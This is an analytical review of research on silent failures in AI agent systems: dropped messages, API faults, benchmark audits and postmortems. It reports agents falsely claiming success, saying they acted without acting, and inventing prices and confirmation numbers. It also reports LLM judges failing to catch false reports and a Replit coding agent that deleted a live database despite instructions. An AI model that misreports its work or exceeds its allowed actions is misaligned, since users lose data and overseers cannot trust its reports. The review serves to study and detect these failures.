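When one agent hands work to another, the message can get lost, arrive late or arrive incomplete. There is little direct evidence on dropped messages, and most of it comes from *When Messages Go Wrong* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which tested teams of agents on 100 tasks, including running an online shop and fixing software.

In the simplest team, a planner sends a request to a worker, the worker gathers evidence using tools, a verifier checks the evidence, and a final agent makes the decision. The researchers intercepted messages at three points: the request to the worker, the tool's result, and the worker's handover of evidence. They deleted messages, delayed them past a deadline, replaced them with old ones, altered them or removed part of their content. They successfully applied 15,882 faults, and 80% of the affected runs failed.

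Zhou and colleagues counted a failure as silent if the work continued without an immediate rejection or stop and the task later failed. Of the 8,335 failures with complete records, 20.7% were silent, but the rate depended heavily on the fault:

| Fault | Share of failures that were silent |
|---|---|
| Part of the content missing | 76.2% |
| Content altered | 26.3% |
| Old message sent again | 10.0% |
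| Request to the worker lost | 2.3% |
| Handover lost or past its deadline | 0% |

A completely missing message was usually easy to notice, because the next agent had nothing to work on. Similarly, in the experiments with faulty tools, agents noticed explicit errors more often than plausible wrong values.

The low rates for lost messages probably depend on the design of these teams. Each agent has a fixed place in the workflow, and the workflow can't continue without the expected message. The loss of an optional warning that no other agent is waiting for might leave no sign. Zhou and colleagues didn't test messages of that kind.

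The 76.2% should also be read with care, because many tasks required the final decision to rest on specific evidence as well as be correct. In one example, a message about a Reddit task lost three required evidence fields, and the verifier accepted it anyway. The final answer was still correct, but the run counted as a failure because the evidence was missing. Only someone who needed the evidence, such as an auditor, would have noticed a problem.

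### Recovering lost information

A team could recover from a lost message only if it had another way to get the information. On the website-administration tasks, the worker uses tools in a loop. In 110 matched runs with DeepSeek V4 Flash, the researchers deleted a tool's result during this loop. A later tool result supplied the data in 82 of these runs, and 74 of those succeeded. The other 28 runs all failed. When the researchers deleted the final handover instead, no agent made another tool call and every run failed.

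Giving the evidence a second path made a large difference. In the Flat version of the team, the worker also sends its evidence directly to the agent that makes the decision. Flat teams completed 53.0% of faulty runs, compared with 3.3% for the simple chain and 3.2% for a team led by a supervisor. On a common set of runs, switching to Flat rescued 19% to 27% of failures, while switching models rescued at most 4.5%. The extra path helped only when the fault came after the worker had collected the evidence, because an earlier fault would leave the same gap in both paths.

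The extra path mostly removed visible failures. Silent failures occurred in 17.6% of runs with the simple chain and 16.6% with the Flat design, where they made up just over half of the remaining failures. An operator who added a second path and then watched only for visible failures could think reliability had improved much more than it had.

Zhou and colleagues also compared two kinds of protection. Resending lost messages and discarding duplicates raised success from 0% to 100% when messages were missing or repeated, but it did little for damaged evidence, because a copy of a damaged message has the same damage. Checking the evidence and collecting it again raised success from 55.6% to 100% when part of the content was missing. In a small follow-up with 18 runs per condition, this second method stopped working when the same fault also affected the recovery messages, and it could not help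 if every path was faulty.

In 3,600 tests with network faults such as packet loss and delay, 36% produced no symptom that the researchers could detect in the agents' messages. Duplicate network packets never caused duplicate messages, but software retries did, as one would expect from Saltzer and colleagues' argument.

### What other multi-agent tests inject

Other fault-injection tests provide less evidence about lost messages than their names might suggest. *MAS-FIRE* (Jia, Deng and colleagues, 2026) tests 15 faults in teams of agents, but none simply drops a message. The three routing faults send a message back to its sender, flood the recipient with copies, or broadcast a message to agents that shouldn't receive it. Other faults rewrite an agent's output before other agents read it, for example by removing an essential constraint from a plan or replacing a fact with a plausible falsehood.

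Jia and colleagues found that agent teams that repeatedly review and revise their work neutralised over 40% of the faults that caused linear teams to collapse. Stronger models weren't always more robust. They reasoned better about damaged content, but they also followed corrupted instructions more strictly. One of the injected faults is an instruction to treat another agent's output as absolute truth, and an agent that obeys it will pass on the other agent's errors.

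AgentChaos, another testing tool, injects faults into the replies that agents receive from the company hosting their language model. It doesn't directly alter messages between agents, but an agent that gets a shortened reply may pass a shortened message to the next one. In its developers' tests of five agent systems with four models, success rates fell by up to 50 percentage points. According to the AgentChaos documentation, shortened and empty replies spread silently and did more harm than faults that looked more severe. Shortened replies were also hard to trace, with a diagnostic accuracy of only 4.3%.

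*When Agentic Executions Fail* (2026) injects faults between agents, including timeouts, 15-second delays and tasks sent to the wrong agent. It tests whether a separate detector can find these faults in the system's logs, but not whether an agent notices when it receives a misdirected task.

### Whether the receiving agent notices

*MASIF* (2026) gives some indirect evidence by examining what happened to errors in multi-agent runs. The agent that made the error corrected it in 20.3% of cases and worked around it in another 14.3%. A manager or planning agent changed the plan in 9.8%. An ordinary downstream agent compensated for the error in only 1.4%.

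These figures count only repairs, so another agent may sometimes have detected an error without fixing it. Many errors also never reached another agent, because the first agent had already dealt with them or they were too trivial to matter. Even so, the 1.4% figure gives little reason to rely on the next agent in the chain to catch errors, unless its job includes checking and it has access to the original data.

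Agents can also send incomplete messages when the network has no fault. *AgentAsk* (2025) examined 824 logs of multi-agent runs, one message at a time. It traced most errors to agents that did their own part inaccurately or passed on unclear or incomplete information. An incomplete message of this kind arrives exactly as it was sent, so resending it, confirming its delivery or comparing checksums wouldn't reveal that anything was missing.

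## Measurements: what agents report compared with what happened

Researchers measure how often agents' final reports are true by running the agents on benchmarks with a working database behind the tools, then comparing each report with the database after the run.

Microsoft's *How we built ThinkingBox to measure whether agents finish the job* explains the method with a hotel booking. A customer asks for a quiet room. At the start, the booking's list of special requests is empty and a support ticket is open. The agent looks up the reservation and says that it has added the request. ThinkingBox then compares the whole database with the expected one, in which the request is on the booking and the ticket is marked as solved. If the list is still empty, the run fails, whatever the agent wrote. The comparison also catches changes that nobody asked for. Each run starts from a fresh copy of the records,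 and only the agent's tools can change them, so any difference comes from that run.

Several outcomes are possible:

| Final database | What the agent did or said | Name |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | Followed the rules and reported accurately | Success |
| Wrong | Claimed that the task was done | False success |
| Wrong | Admitted that it couldn't do the task | Honest failure |
| Correct | Broke a rule or misinformed the customer on the way | Corrupt success |

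### How often agents claim a success that didn't happen

In *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, Advani (2026) looked for false success in 9,876 runs of tau2-bench, a benchmark in which agents handle customer-service requests from a simulated user. The runs came from a public leaderboard and covered eight model families, including Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro. Of these runs, 1,730 failed because the final state didn't match the task's requirements.

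| Domain | Runs | Failed runs | False success | Honest failure | Unclear |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 1,797 | 393 | 45% | 38% | 17% |
| Retail | 4,029 | 895 | 47% | 28% | 24% |
| Telecom | 4,050 | 442 | 3% | 79% | 18% |

The last three columns are shares of the failed runs. To label these runs, Advani searched each agent's closing message for set phrases. "Successfully", "has been" and "you're all set" counted as claims of success, while "I cannot", "I'm sorry" and offers to transfer the customer to a human counted as admissions of failure. Messages with both kinds of phrase, or neither, were labelled unclear. In a manual check of 200 runs, the automatic label matched the human one in 91.5% of cases. GPT-5, given the same runs and definitions, matched the human label in 83.5%.

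The phrases show that an agent claimed something, but not that the claim was false. Suppose an agent cancels a booking against the airline's policy and tells the customer that it has been cancelled. The statement is true, but the method labels the run a false success because the run failed and the message contains "has been". Some of the 616 false successes may therefore be accurate reports of the wrong action.

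Someone who reads a success message wants to know how likely it is to be false, which the table does not show. If every successful airline and retail run ended with a claim of success, about 12% of the success claims in those two domains were false. The share was higher if some successful runs ended without a claim.

False successes made up 13% of failures for GPT-5.2, 30–35% for the two Claude models and 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking, a reasoning model. Advani found that the Qwen model's reasoning tended to contain arguments that the request should have worked, rather than checks of whether it had. This is only one model, but it shows that a long chain of reasoning doesn't guarantee an accurate report.

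The low telecom figure is based on only 15 false successes. Advani suggests it may be low because the simulated customer in telecom can also act and check the result, whereas in the airline and retail domains only the agent can change the records. A telecom agent that wrongly says a phone is fixed may hear from the customer that it isn't. If this explanation is right, giving someone else a way to check an agent's work would prevent many false reports.

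Advani presents this as a hypothesis, because tau2-bench has only one domain of this kind and it differs from the others in more than one way. The search phrases may also be a cause. Many of them concern refunds, bookings and orders, so they may miss a claim such as "your data is working again". That probably doesn't explain the whole gap, because even if every unclear telecom message were a false claim, the share would be only 21%.

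AppWorld is a benchmark of simulated personal apps for tasks such as email, shopping and payments. When an agent finishes, it writes "success" or "fail" in a status field, so researchers don't have to interpret phrases to tell which it reported. Advani analysed 1,879 failed runs that had a status, and in 1,425 of them (75.8%) the agent had written "success".

This figure is weak evidence about current agents because the runs used GPT-4o, GPT-4 Turbo, Llama 3 and DeepSeek Coder, which are all old models. It also excludes runs that stopped without writing a status, of which the two agent designs in the sample had 1,042. If all of those runs failed, false claims accounted for about 49% of failures.

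Advani excluded two other agent designs because they wrote "success" in all 2,602 runs in which they recorded a status, whether or not the task had succeeded. A firm that relies on a status field should therefore check whether its agent ever writes "fail".

In the runs that Advani kept, false claims of success made up the largest share of failures on the easiest tasks, at 88%, compared with 70% on the hardest. On easy tasks, agents that falsely claimed success made 23 calls on average, while those that admitted failure made 37. In a typical false success, the agent made many calls that read data and few or none that changed anything, then claimed that the task was done.

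Researchers have seen similar mismatches in other settings. *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Baek, Noh and colleagues, 2026) describes a joint test by the Singapore and Korea AI Safety Institutes on office, customer-service and personal tasks. Some agents' claims didn't match their actions. In *From Language to Action* (Shaji, Huppertz and colleagues, 2026), language models controlled a simulated household robot and reported whether each task had succeeded. Some reported successes that hadn't happened.

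### Language models as overseers

A firm could use a second language model to flag false claims in each transcript. Advani tested five models as judges, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, on about 300 tau2-bench runs. Each model judged whether the agent had completed the task and gave a confidence rating, which Advani converted into a suspicion score.

Advani rated the judges by AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). This is the probability that a judge gives a randomly chosen false success a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen true success. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.

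The highest score from any judge was 0.64, by Claude Sonnet 4.5 when Advani removed the agent's closing message. With the message included, the same judge scored 0.58, or 0.63 if it also had the full task specification with the expected actions. Asking judges to use a checklist or go through the transcript turn by turn didn't produce a better result.

The judges seem to have believed the agents' own reports. On a scale from 0 to 1, three of them rated runs with confident closing phrases an average of 0.27 to 0.36 higher for completeness than runs with admissions of failure. A claim of success is much less reliable than an admission of failure, which is good evidence that the task failed.

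Much simpler programs did better. Advani trained classifiers that look only at which words and word pairs appear in a closing message, and they scored 0.83 to 0.85 on tasks that weren't in their training data. A small neural network trained for the same purpose scored no higher.

Advani also compared how many false successes each method catches if it flags the most suspicious 10% of runs for a person to review. The classifier caught 72% and the best judge 13%, but this comparison is unfair to the judge because false successes seem to have been much more common in its test. Of the flagged runs, 50% were false successes for the classifier and 58% for the judge. Combined with the catch rates, these figures imply that false successes made up about 7% of all runs in the classifier's test and about 45% in the judge's. Even a perfect judge could therefore have caught only about 22% of them by flagging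 10% of runs. AUROC is the better comparison because it doesn't depend on how common false successes are.

On AppWorld, the best judge had an AUROC of 0.54 and the best classifier 0.95, but this result is weak evidence about oversight. All of the runs in that test had failed, and the two groups differed only in whether the agent wrote "success" or "fail". A judge that correctly rated every run as incomplete would give both groups the same score, and so have an AUROC of 0.5. The classifier predicted something an overseer could read in the status field.

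The tau2-bench classifiers worked well on new models, averaging an AUROC of about 0.9 on model families that weren't in their training data. They did much worse on new kinds of work, scoring only about 0.7 when tested on a domain (airline or retail) that was left out of training. Adding 100 labelled false successes and 100 labelled honest failures from that domain raised the simplest classifier's score to 0.83. To get those labels, a firm would first have to check the real outcomes of many runs.

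Advani recommends using classifiers to choose which runs a person should review, and checking the records directly when the stakes are high. For the $40 charge, reading the record back from the payment service would be more reliable than using a classifier or a judge. The judges in this study were fairly old models that could only read a transcript, so the results don't show how well a current model that could query the records would do.

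### Failures that look finished

ThinkingBox's benchmark has 507 tasks in retail, travel, car insurance, and internal support at a bank and a consulting firm. Microsoft first tested 12 models, running each task 20 times. GPT-5.4 did best, succeeding in 65% of runs, but it passed all 20 runs on only 128 tasks and failed all 20 on 45. On most of the rest, a single run could have given a misleading impression of the agent's reliability.

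*One Success Isn't Reliability* (Li, Ko and colleagues, 2026) extended the comparison to 18 models. Claude Opus 5 succeeded in 66.5% of runs, about the same as GPT-5.4, but passed all 20 attempts on 241 tasks. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in only 58% of runs yet passed all 20 attempts on 231 tasks, so its results were much more consistent than you would expect from its average success rate.

They also took 79,853 failed runs from 12 models and counted how many would have passed simpler checks that don't look at the database:

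| Simpler check | Failed runs that would pass |
|---|---|
| The agent ended normally with a final message and no open question | 85% |
| It had also called a tool that changes records | 81% |
| The last tool reply also contained no explicit error | 67% |

The strictest of these checks would have missed two-thirds of the failures. In 43% of the failed runs, the database contained a change that the task didn't call for. Someone checking only for the requested change would have missed it.

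An agent can pass all three checks and still admit in its final message that part of the task failed, so the 67% isn't a rate of false success. ThinkingBox doesn't grade the final message in 477 of its 507 tasks. In most of them, an agent that updates the right booking but gives the customer the wrong date would still pass.

### Corrupt success

Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026), in *Beyond Task Completion*, studied what checks of the final database miss. They use "corrupt success" for runs that reach the correct final state but violate procedure on the way. No run can be both a corrupt success and a false success, because a false success ends in the wrong state.

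The study ran GPT-5, Kimi-K2-Thinking and Mistral-Large-3 on the airline and retail tasks of tau-bench, the predecessor of tau2-bench. GPT-5 then judged whether each agent had followed the company's policy, described that policy correctly, reported data accurately, done what it claimed to have done, respected the customer's wishes and answered the customer's questions. Between 27% and 78% of the successes, depending on the model and domain, failed at least one of these checks and were classed as corrupt. In retail, excluding corrupt successes lowered Mistral's success rate from 68% to 16% and Kimi's from 61% to 27%, which put Kimi ahead of Mistral.

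Many of these violations are silent failures for the customer. Mistral invented prices, flight details and confirmation numbers, none of which affected the database. GPT-5 repeatedly told customers it would carry out an action and then never made the tool call. The benchmark may have caused some of these missing calls, because the simulated customer occasionally confirmed an action and ended the conversation in the same message, so the agent had no chance to act.

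Cao and colleagues read all 131 airline runs that the judge had classed as corrupt successes, and confirmed 94–95% of them. Advani's language-model judges did poorly, but they had to decide whether a whole task had succeeded. GPT-5 had to answer narrower questions that could be checked against the transcript, such as whether an agent had quoted a price that no tool had returned. ThinkingBox also gives its judges narrow questions. In the hotel example, a judge decides only whether the agent told the customer that the quiet room was subject to availability.

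The manual review covered only the runs that GPT-5 had flagged, so it doesn't show how many violations GPT-5 missed. GPT-5 judged its own runs as well as those of competing models, and the review would not have revealed whether it missed more violations in its own.

### Whether the agent could have known

A false-success rate doesn't show whether the agent had the information it needed to report correctly. To find that out, researchers would have to compare each claim with what the agent had read, as well as with the database.

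In one ThinkingBox run, the agent reported success even though it had received an error. An employee of the fictional bank had read-only access to an admin panel and asked for permission to make changes. The agent called the tool that grants access, which returned an error because the employee already had access to the panel. The agent should have removed the old access first. Instead it told the employee, "I've updated your access accordingly." The access stayed read-only, and the agent never created the support ticket that the bank's rules required.

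On average across models, about 80% of ThinkingBox failures included such a warning sign: a tool error, an unmet precondition or an unsuccessful lookup from which the agent didn't recover. The agent couldn't necessarily have known the final result in all of these runs, because the category includes any run with such an error, even if the agent also made a different mistake that produced no warning.

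Agents often have much less evidence when they duplicate an action. In Li's sandbox, agents caused at least one duplicate in 1,279 runs of the main experiment. They reported the task as completed in 90% of these runs. In 80%, they also listed no action as uncertain, although the instructions required them to fill in a field for this in the final report.

Judging by the duplicate rates for each fault, nearly half of the duplicates came from redelivery, which gives the agent no warning, so it would be wrong to conclude that agents concealed what they knew in 90% of cases. Nearly 40% came from late commits, where the agent had at least seen a timeout and could have listed the action as uncertain. Only about 15% came from faults that an immediate read-back could have resolved.

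## Field evidence: audits of live tools and postmortems of deployed agents

Researchers chose most of the faults in the experiments above. To learn which faults occur in real systems, they can audit live tools by sending requests and checking the replies. They can also read postmortems, written accounts of what went wrong in deployed systems.

### Databases that ignore a filter

Dip and colleagues audited 15 public research APIs, which software uses to query databases of genes, chemicals, scientific papers and similar records. They sent each API an unfiltered query, the same query with the documented filter, and two or three versions with a plausible mistake in the filter's name. Ten of the 15 ignored at least one misnamed filter and returned the unfiltered count with status 200.

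For example, to count only human genes in the gene database of the US National Center for Biotechnology Information (NCBI), a caller has to write `human[orgn]` inside the search text. For the researchers' query, the correct count was 1,567. A caller who instead adds `organism=human` as a separate filter gets the unfiltered count, 37,885, with no warning.

One way to detect an ignored filter is to change its value. A working filter should give different counts for humans and mice, while an ignored one gives 37,885 for both. This check caught 26 of the 28 ignored filter names.

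| Database | Count returned | Correct count | Times too large |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChEMBL (bioactive molecules) | 2,921,148 | 4,225 | 691 |
| UniProtKB (proteins) | 55,460 | 666 | 83 |
| NCBI gene | 37,885 | 1,567 | 24 |
| GitHub search (software projects) | 55,661 | 17,225 | 3.2 |
| iNaturalist (wildlife sightings) | 18,185 | 11,212 | 1.6 |

The smaller errors may do more harm because they are harder to notice. A chemist who expects a few thousand molecules will probably question a count of 2.9 million, but 18,185 sightings look as believable as 11,212. Half of the ten APIs returned counts that were at most about four times too large.

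Dip and colleagues tried two other mistakes. Three APIs ignored a filter if its value contained a typo, such as a bad date. When asked for too many records, six of the 14 APIs they could test returned fewer without an error. In all, 11 of the 15 APIs had at least one silent fault. Only three (OpenAlex, Crossref and openFDA) rejected all three kinds of mistake.

A shortened page is sometimes easier to detect than an ignored filter, because the reply may include the total number of matches. ChEMBL and DataCite include it, but after the list of records. The researchers' harness passed only the first 1,500 characters of each reply to the model, so they had to move the total to the front to keep it from being cut off.

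Dip and colleagues tested whether agents would notice an ignored filter by giving seven open-weight models counting tasks on nine of the APIs. With correct documentation, the models got 92.1% of the counts right. When one filter name in the documentation was slightly wrong, they reported a wrong count 89.8% of the time. Three GPT-5.6 models did so in 57.8% of runs. The researchers' checking layer, SilentGuard, greatly reduced both error rates.

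This audit recorded how real APIs responded to mistakes the researchers invented. The results therefore show what happens when a caller gets a filter wrong, but not how often agents do so in ordinary work.

### Rules that software can check

The people-search service that returns nothing for "vice_president" comes from a wider audit by Li and colleagues, who wanted to know what predicts a silent failure. They sent 219 slightly altered requests to live commercial services from 27 vendors. Leaving out requests that the service understood anyway, the result depended on where the vendor had written the rule:

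| Where the rule appears | Explicit error | Silent failure |
|---|---|---|
| In the schema, as a list of values or another checkable limit | 111 of 111 | 0 of 111 |
| Only in the description, as prose | 17 of 61 | 44 of 61 |

The vendors deserve little credit for the 111 errors. Li and colleagues accessed the vendors' services through Monid, a company that offers many of them through one interface. Monid's software rejected 110 of the 111 requests before they reached a vendor, which it could do because the schemas contained the rules. The researchers are affiliated with Monid, and this comparison reflects well on the company.

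The audit of 2,501 public API descriptions doesn't depend on Monid. Only 15.2% of their 721,320 parameters had any rule that software could check, and 40.1% of the descriptions stated at least one rule only in prose.

Li and colleagues also tested 12 models on ordinary search tasks. One service accepts at least 18 department names, but its description gives only one example, "executive". It accepts "hr" and returns nothing for "human_resources". None of the models' 88 attempts used an accepted name. When the researchers listed the accepted names in the schema, there were no such failures in 89 attempts.

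Agents tried a different value in only 11 of the 94 full runs that ended with an empty result, and none of those 11 found the records. In one run, the agent removed the filter altogether and got 42.6 million records. In 41% of the 94 runs, the agent told the user that no such people existed, and in 12% it invented a figure.

### Where ToolUniverse loses information

A correct request can still return too little information. Singh and colleagues looked for such cases in ToolUniverse, a platform that connects agents to scientific databases and software. Two layers between the agent and a database can lose information: the database's API and the wrapper, which is code that adapts the API for agents.

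They used the definition of silent failure described earlier, which counts a shortfall only if nobody adequately discloses it. The audit had four stages:

1. A coding agent read each tool's documentation, release notes and bug reports, and listed places where the website, API and wrapper seemed to disagree.
2. The researchers turned each suspected problem into a specific question, such as a request for the disorder score of each part of a named protein. The questions didn't mention the suspected problem.
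3. An agent using Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite answered the questions through ToolUniverse, and the coding agent judged whether the failure had occurred. The researchers tested each suspected problem with several questions.
4. For 15 of the 63 databases and other resources in the sample, two of the researchers checked the results by hand.

Of 198 test cases, 91 (46%) were confirmed failures. The failure rate was above 50% for seven of the 15 resources and highest for Expression Atlas, at 75%.

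| Where the failure arose | Confirmed failures | Example |
|---|---|---|
| API | 52 | AMPSphere's website shows how likely a peptide is to kill microbes, but its API leaves this out |
| Wrapper | 25 | BV-BRC's API returns quality scores for microbial genomes, but the wrapper removes them |
| Underlying tool, agent or unknown | 14 | An agent read a statistical score of 500 as a raw count |

In the last example, the agent had the correct score but not the correct interpretation of it. The score came from ChIP-Atlas, a database about how proteins bind to DNA, and equals −10 × log₁₀(q), where a smaller q means stronger statistical evidence. A score of 500 therefore means that q is 10⁻⁵⁰.

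A better model might have interpreted that score correctly, but it couldn't have recovered the genome quality scores that the wrapper removed, and it would have had no sign that they were missing. At least 77 of the 91 failures arose in the API or wrapper, so replacing the model would probably prevent only some of them.

The researchers tested only places where they already suspected a problem, so the 46% isn't an estimate of how often ToolUniverse fails. They warn against treating the proportions as typical. Their paper describes the 15 resources both as randomly chosen and as chosen because of suspected failures. Some of the confirmed cases are closer to missing features. For example, KEGG, a database of biological pathways, offers analysis tools on its website that its API lacks, and an agent that told the user this would not be failing silently.

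### Frameworks with no instructions for failure

Sethi and colleagues read the standard prompts of nine frameworks for building agents and found that a framework can also leave an agent unprepared for a failed call. They recorded the exact version of each prompt because frameworks change often.

The researchers named only the three frameworks whose prompts they also tested. The rate of dishonest answers was 13.4% with LlamaIndex's prompt and 12.1% with smolagents', about half the rate with CrewAI's. CrewAI's prompt has the most strongly worded requirement for a final answer, which may explain the difference, although the researchers tested smolagents using a different procedure.

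The audit covered only prompts. A framework's code may catch some errors before they reach the model, and developers can add their own instructions. But a developer who relies on the standard prompt gives the model no instructions on how to report a failed call.

### Eight weeks of failures in one system

Wei Wu's *When Errors Become Narratives* has the most detailed postmortems. It describes 22 of the failures of a personal assistant that Wu owns and operates. The assistant has run on one Mac since March 2026. It answers messages on WhatsApp and Discord and runs about 40 scheduled jobs, including daily digests based on more than 1,100 notes. By the end of the study in June, it had 4,286 automated tests and 827 checks on its code and configuration.

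Wu included every incident between 9 April and 2 June that reached the running system, went unnoticed while all automated indicators looked normal, and had a complete postmortem. The silences lasted from 13 hours to 60 days. Wu sorted the incidents by how the error escaped notice:

| How the error escaped notice | Incidents | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The computer behaved differently from the one used for development | 1 | A safety script needed a command that macOS lacks, so it reported every tool as unavailable |
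| The code relied on a false assumption | 4 | A program expected a model's output in a fixed order of lines. The model left one out, and text appeared under the wrong headings |
| Software discarded the error or its cause | 5 | A digest failed for two days with "Bad Gateway". Three programs in turn had dropped the real cause, a used-up free quota |
| A model turned bad input into a plausible falsehood | 4 | A digest announced a software release that had never happened |
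| Someone missed an operational step, or a diagnostic tool failed | 8 | A finished daily job never ran because nobody had added it to the schedule |

The 60-day silence belongs to the last group. Backups to an external drive kept failing with a permission error, and over several weeks the investigation ruled out six explanations. The cause was that macOS doesn't give scheduled jobs full disk access by default. macOS had also blocked the diagnostic tools, and the system recorded their empty output as normal. After the investigation, the tools recorded denied access as a separate result.

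A test or the next run usually exposed failures in ordinary code quickly. The failures that went unnoticed longest involved things no test covered, such as permissions, installation and the monitoring itself.

### How an error message became an industry analysis

One of the assistant's nightly jobs, called "dream", looks for themes across about 290 notes. It first asks a language model to extract the important points from batches of notes, then asks a model to combine them. One night it produced a report on an event that hadn't happened:

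1. Text copied from a website contained a malformed character. The program that was writing the request to the model crashed on it, which left the request incomplete.
2. The software that passes requests to the model rejected it with an error, "HTTP Error 400: Bad JSON".
3. A logging function printed the error to standard output, the channel that programs normally use for their results.
4. The script that had called the function saved everything on that channel as if it were the points extracted from the notes.
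5. The second model call received a collection of error messages and a request to find themes. The model wrote a confident analysis of a "Hugging Face platform crisis", about the company that hosts AI models and datasets.
6. The assistant sent this to the user as a routine digest.

The error was explicit at the second step, but by the fifth it was no longer marked as an error and had become ordinary data. The model therefore faced what Sethi and colleagues call an unsignalled failure. A more careful model might have recognised the error messages, but this one had no instruction to look for them and no reply marked as failed.

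Wu calls this kind of failure "fail-plausible". The most important repair changed only a few characters, making the logging function send its messages to a separate error channel. After that, even if the same malformed character caused another crash, the error message could not end up among the notes.

A similar leak affected the assistant's conversations when a monitoring program's alert entered the chat history as if the assistant had written it. When the user asked an unrelated question 36 minutes later, the model replied that it was following up on the alert and told the user to change a security setting in macOS. The system now removes alerts from the history before the model reads it.

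### The 67 checks that ran nothing

The assistant's 827 checks are short pieces of code in a configuration file. A program runs them every day and reports any rule the system has broken. The program read each check's code from a field with a particular name, but 67 checks had their code in a field with a different name, so the program ran an empty piece of code for each of them.

An empty program finishes without an error, so all 67 checks passed. They kept passing for months. The paper's range of 13 hours to 60 days apparently excludes this case because Wu didn't count it as a separate incident. The faulty checks covered 21 of the system's rules. Because of an earlier bug, the same program's summary counted checks that failed but not checks that crashed, so it showed every rule as holding when some checks hadn't worked at all.

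A check that runs nothing produces the same line in the daily report as one that finds nothing wrong, so reading the report more carefully wouldn't have exposed the fault. Wu added a new check, deliberately broke the rule it was supposed to enforce, and discovered the fault when the check still passed.

### The file that muted every reply

The 13-hour silence began with an agent taking notes:

1. After dealing with an alert, the agent wrote that the task was complete in a file called HEARTBEAT.md. It had chosen what looked like an ordinary name for a notes file.
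2. OpenClaw, the open-source framework underneath the assistant, reserves that name. If the file contains any text, the framework tells the model to reply with a short code whenever nothing needs attention.
3. The user sent messages, and the model answered each one with the code.
4. The software that delivers the assistant's messages removes the code, so that routine check-ins don't bother the user. Nothing remained to send.

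The file tool had done what the agent requested, so reading the file back would have shown the notes in place. The harmful effect occurred elsewhere, and the tool's reply did not include it. The assistant's software now intercepts any attempt by the model to write to that file.

Of the failures the paper reports, this one went unnoticed for the shortest time, perhaps because someone who sends a message expects an answer. The nightly digest about a platform crisis, by contrast, arrived on time and looked like all the others.

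### Triggers, amplifiers and concealers

Wu's postmortems divide each failure into a trigger that starts it, an amplifier, which is the design weakness that lets it spread, and a concealer that keeps people from noticing it. In the false report about Hugging Face, the trigger was the malformed character and the amplifier was the script that saved error messages as data. The concealer was presumably the digest, because it read like a normal one.

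Removing only the trigger leaves the system open to the next one. Websites will always contain odd characters, and even if a developer filtered out this one, error messages would still enter the notes whenever a request failed for another reason. Sending error messages to a separate channel stopped them from entering the notes and amplifying the failure.

Several faults can also combine to hide a failure. In one outage of the software that connects the assistant to its messaging services, three safeguards failed. A filter for quiet hours blocked the alerts, including those on the emergency channel, and would have blocked a fourth alarm sent through it too. A monitoring program recorded a warning but didn't send it to anyone, and a restart script reported success without checking that the software was working.

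Two days after the system's developers fixed a script that used a piece of code without loading it first, an automated tool introduced the same error into eight scripts. A safeguard skipped the broken code, so the new validation never ran and all the tests passed.

Wu reports that no mistake came back after the developers wrote a program to search the whole codebase for it. This is encouraging but weak evidence, because the study covered only eight weeks and some of the programs had existed for much less time.

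### Breaking a system to test its alarms

Wu finds dead alarms with a method called sabotage validation, which applies fault injection to the alarm instead of the agent. A developer deliberately causes the problem an alarm is supposed to detect, checks whether the alarm goes off, and then undoes the damage.

Besides the 67 empty checks, this exposed checks that searched the code for a phrase and found it in their own text, and tests whose sample data contained the same wrong assumption as the code. All of these had looked healthy because they passed every day.

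A firm could test its billing alarms the same way, by making the payment service in a test account return "ok" without charging the card and then checking whether finance gets an alert. If no alert arrives, the firm has discovered the broken alarm without losing any money.

Sabotage can test only the failures that someone thinks of. Wu reviewed the first 15 incidents and found that the checks in place beforehand would have fully caught none and given partial warning of two. In 12 of the 15, nobody had thought to check for that kind of problem. The checks that developers added afterwards would at least partly block a repeat of 13.

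The study included only incidents that the automated checks had missed, so it is unsurprising that the checks caught none of them. The 12 cases are more informative because they show that most of the misses were failures people hadn't imagined, which better versions of the existing checks wouldn't have caught.

### Who noticed, and what the study leaves out

A person reading the assistant's output discovered about 70% of the silent failures. The clues were often vague, such as a digest that seemed shallow or an analysis that hadn't arrived. Patients' questions also exposed the lost medical orders at the US Department of Veterans Affairs. Someone who wants a result can notice a problem without knowing anything about the software.

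Wu responded by setting aside half an hour a week to read the assistant's output, with no programming allowed. A language model also began to review the previous day's output. It found several real problems, including a fabrication and two bugs in its own code, but it also wrongly reported that a text had been cut short.

The 70% figure is a rough estimate from one system with an unusually attentive owner. An assistant that sends its owner several digests a day also gives them many chances to notice a problem, whereas an agent that updates billing records overnight may produce nothing that anyone reads.

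Wu and Claude, Anthropic's model, classified the incidents without anyone from outside the project. Claude had also helped build the system, write the postmortems and draft the paper. Wu has published all 22 postmortems and the code, so other researchers could repeat the classification, but the paper reports no measure of how often independent readers would agree.

The study's most important omission is failures that nobody had noticed by the time it ended, which unavoidably had no postmortems. The true number of silent failures is therefore unknown, and the longest may have gone unnoticed for much more than 60 days. The study provides good evidence that these failures happen in a heavily tested system, and of how they develop, but it can't show how common they are in other systems.

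### Public reports of agents that built on a failed command

Other accounts come from users who lost work. The best-known concerns Gemini CLI, a coding agent from Google that can run commands on a user's computer. In July 2025, a product manager named Anuraag Gupta asked it to rename a folder and move the contents into a new subfolder. The AI Incident Database's *Google Gemini CLI Reportedly Deletes User Files After Misinterpreting Command Sequence* and a news report filed with it give this sequence:

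1. The agent correctly pointed out that it couldn't rename the folder it was working in. It proposed creating a new folder and moving the files there.
2. It ran the command to create the folder. The command failed, and the folder never existed.
3. The agent continued as if the folder were there and ran a series of move commands.
4. The moves overwrote all but one of the files.
5. Attempts to restore them failed, and the agent admitted to an "unacceptable, irreversible failure".

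If the destination folder doesn't exist, a move command can rename the file to the folder's name. Each file moved there would then replace the one before it, which would explain why only one was left.

It's unclear from these accounts whether the agent overlooked an error message or never received a usable one. Either way, listing the folder's contents before the first move would have shown that the folder didn't exist. The read-back had to come before the moves, because afterward it could only have confirmed the loss.

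The database lists the incident as an allegation. Its entry relies on Gupta's own report, a session record that the editors describe as purported, and one news article. Reports often pair the incident with another from the same month, in which Replit's coding agent deleted a live database despite instructions not to change any code, as Slashdot's *Two Major AI Coding Tools Wiped Out User Data* recounts. That agent ignored an instruction, which is a different problem from continuing as if a failed command had worked.

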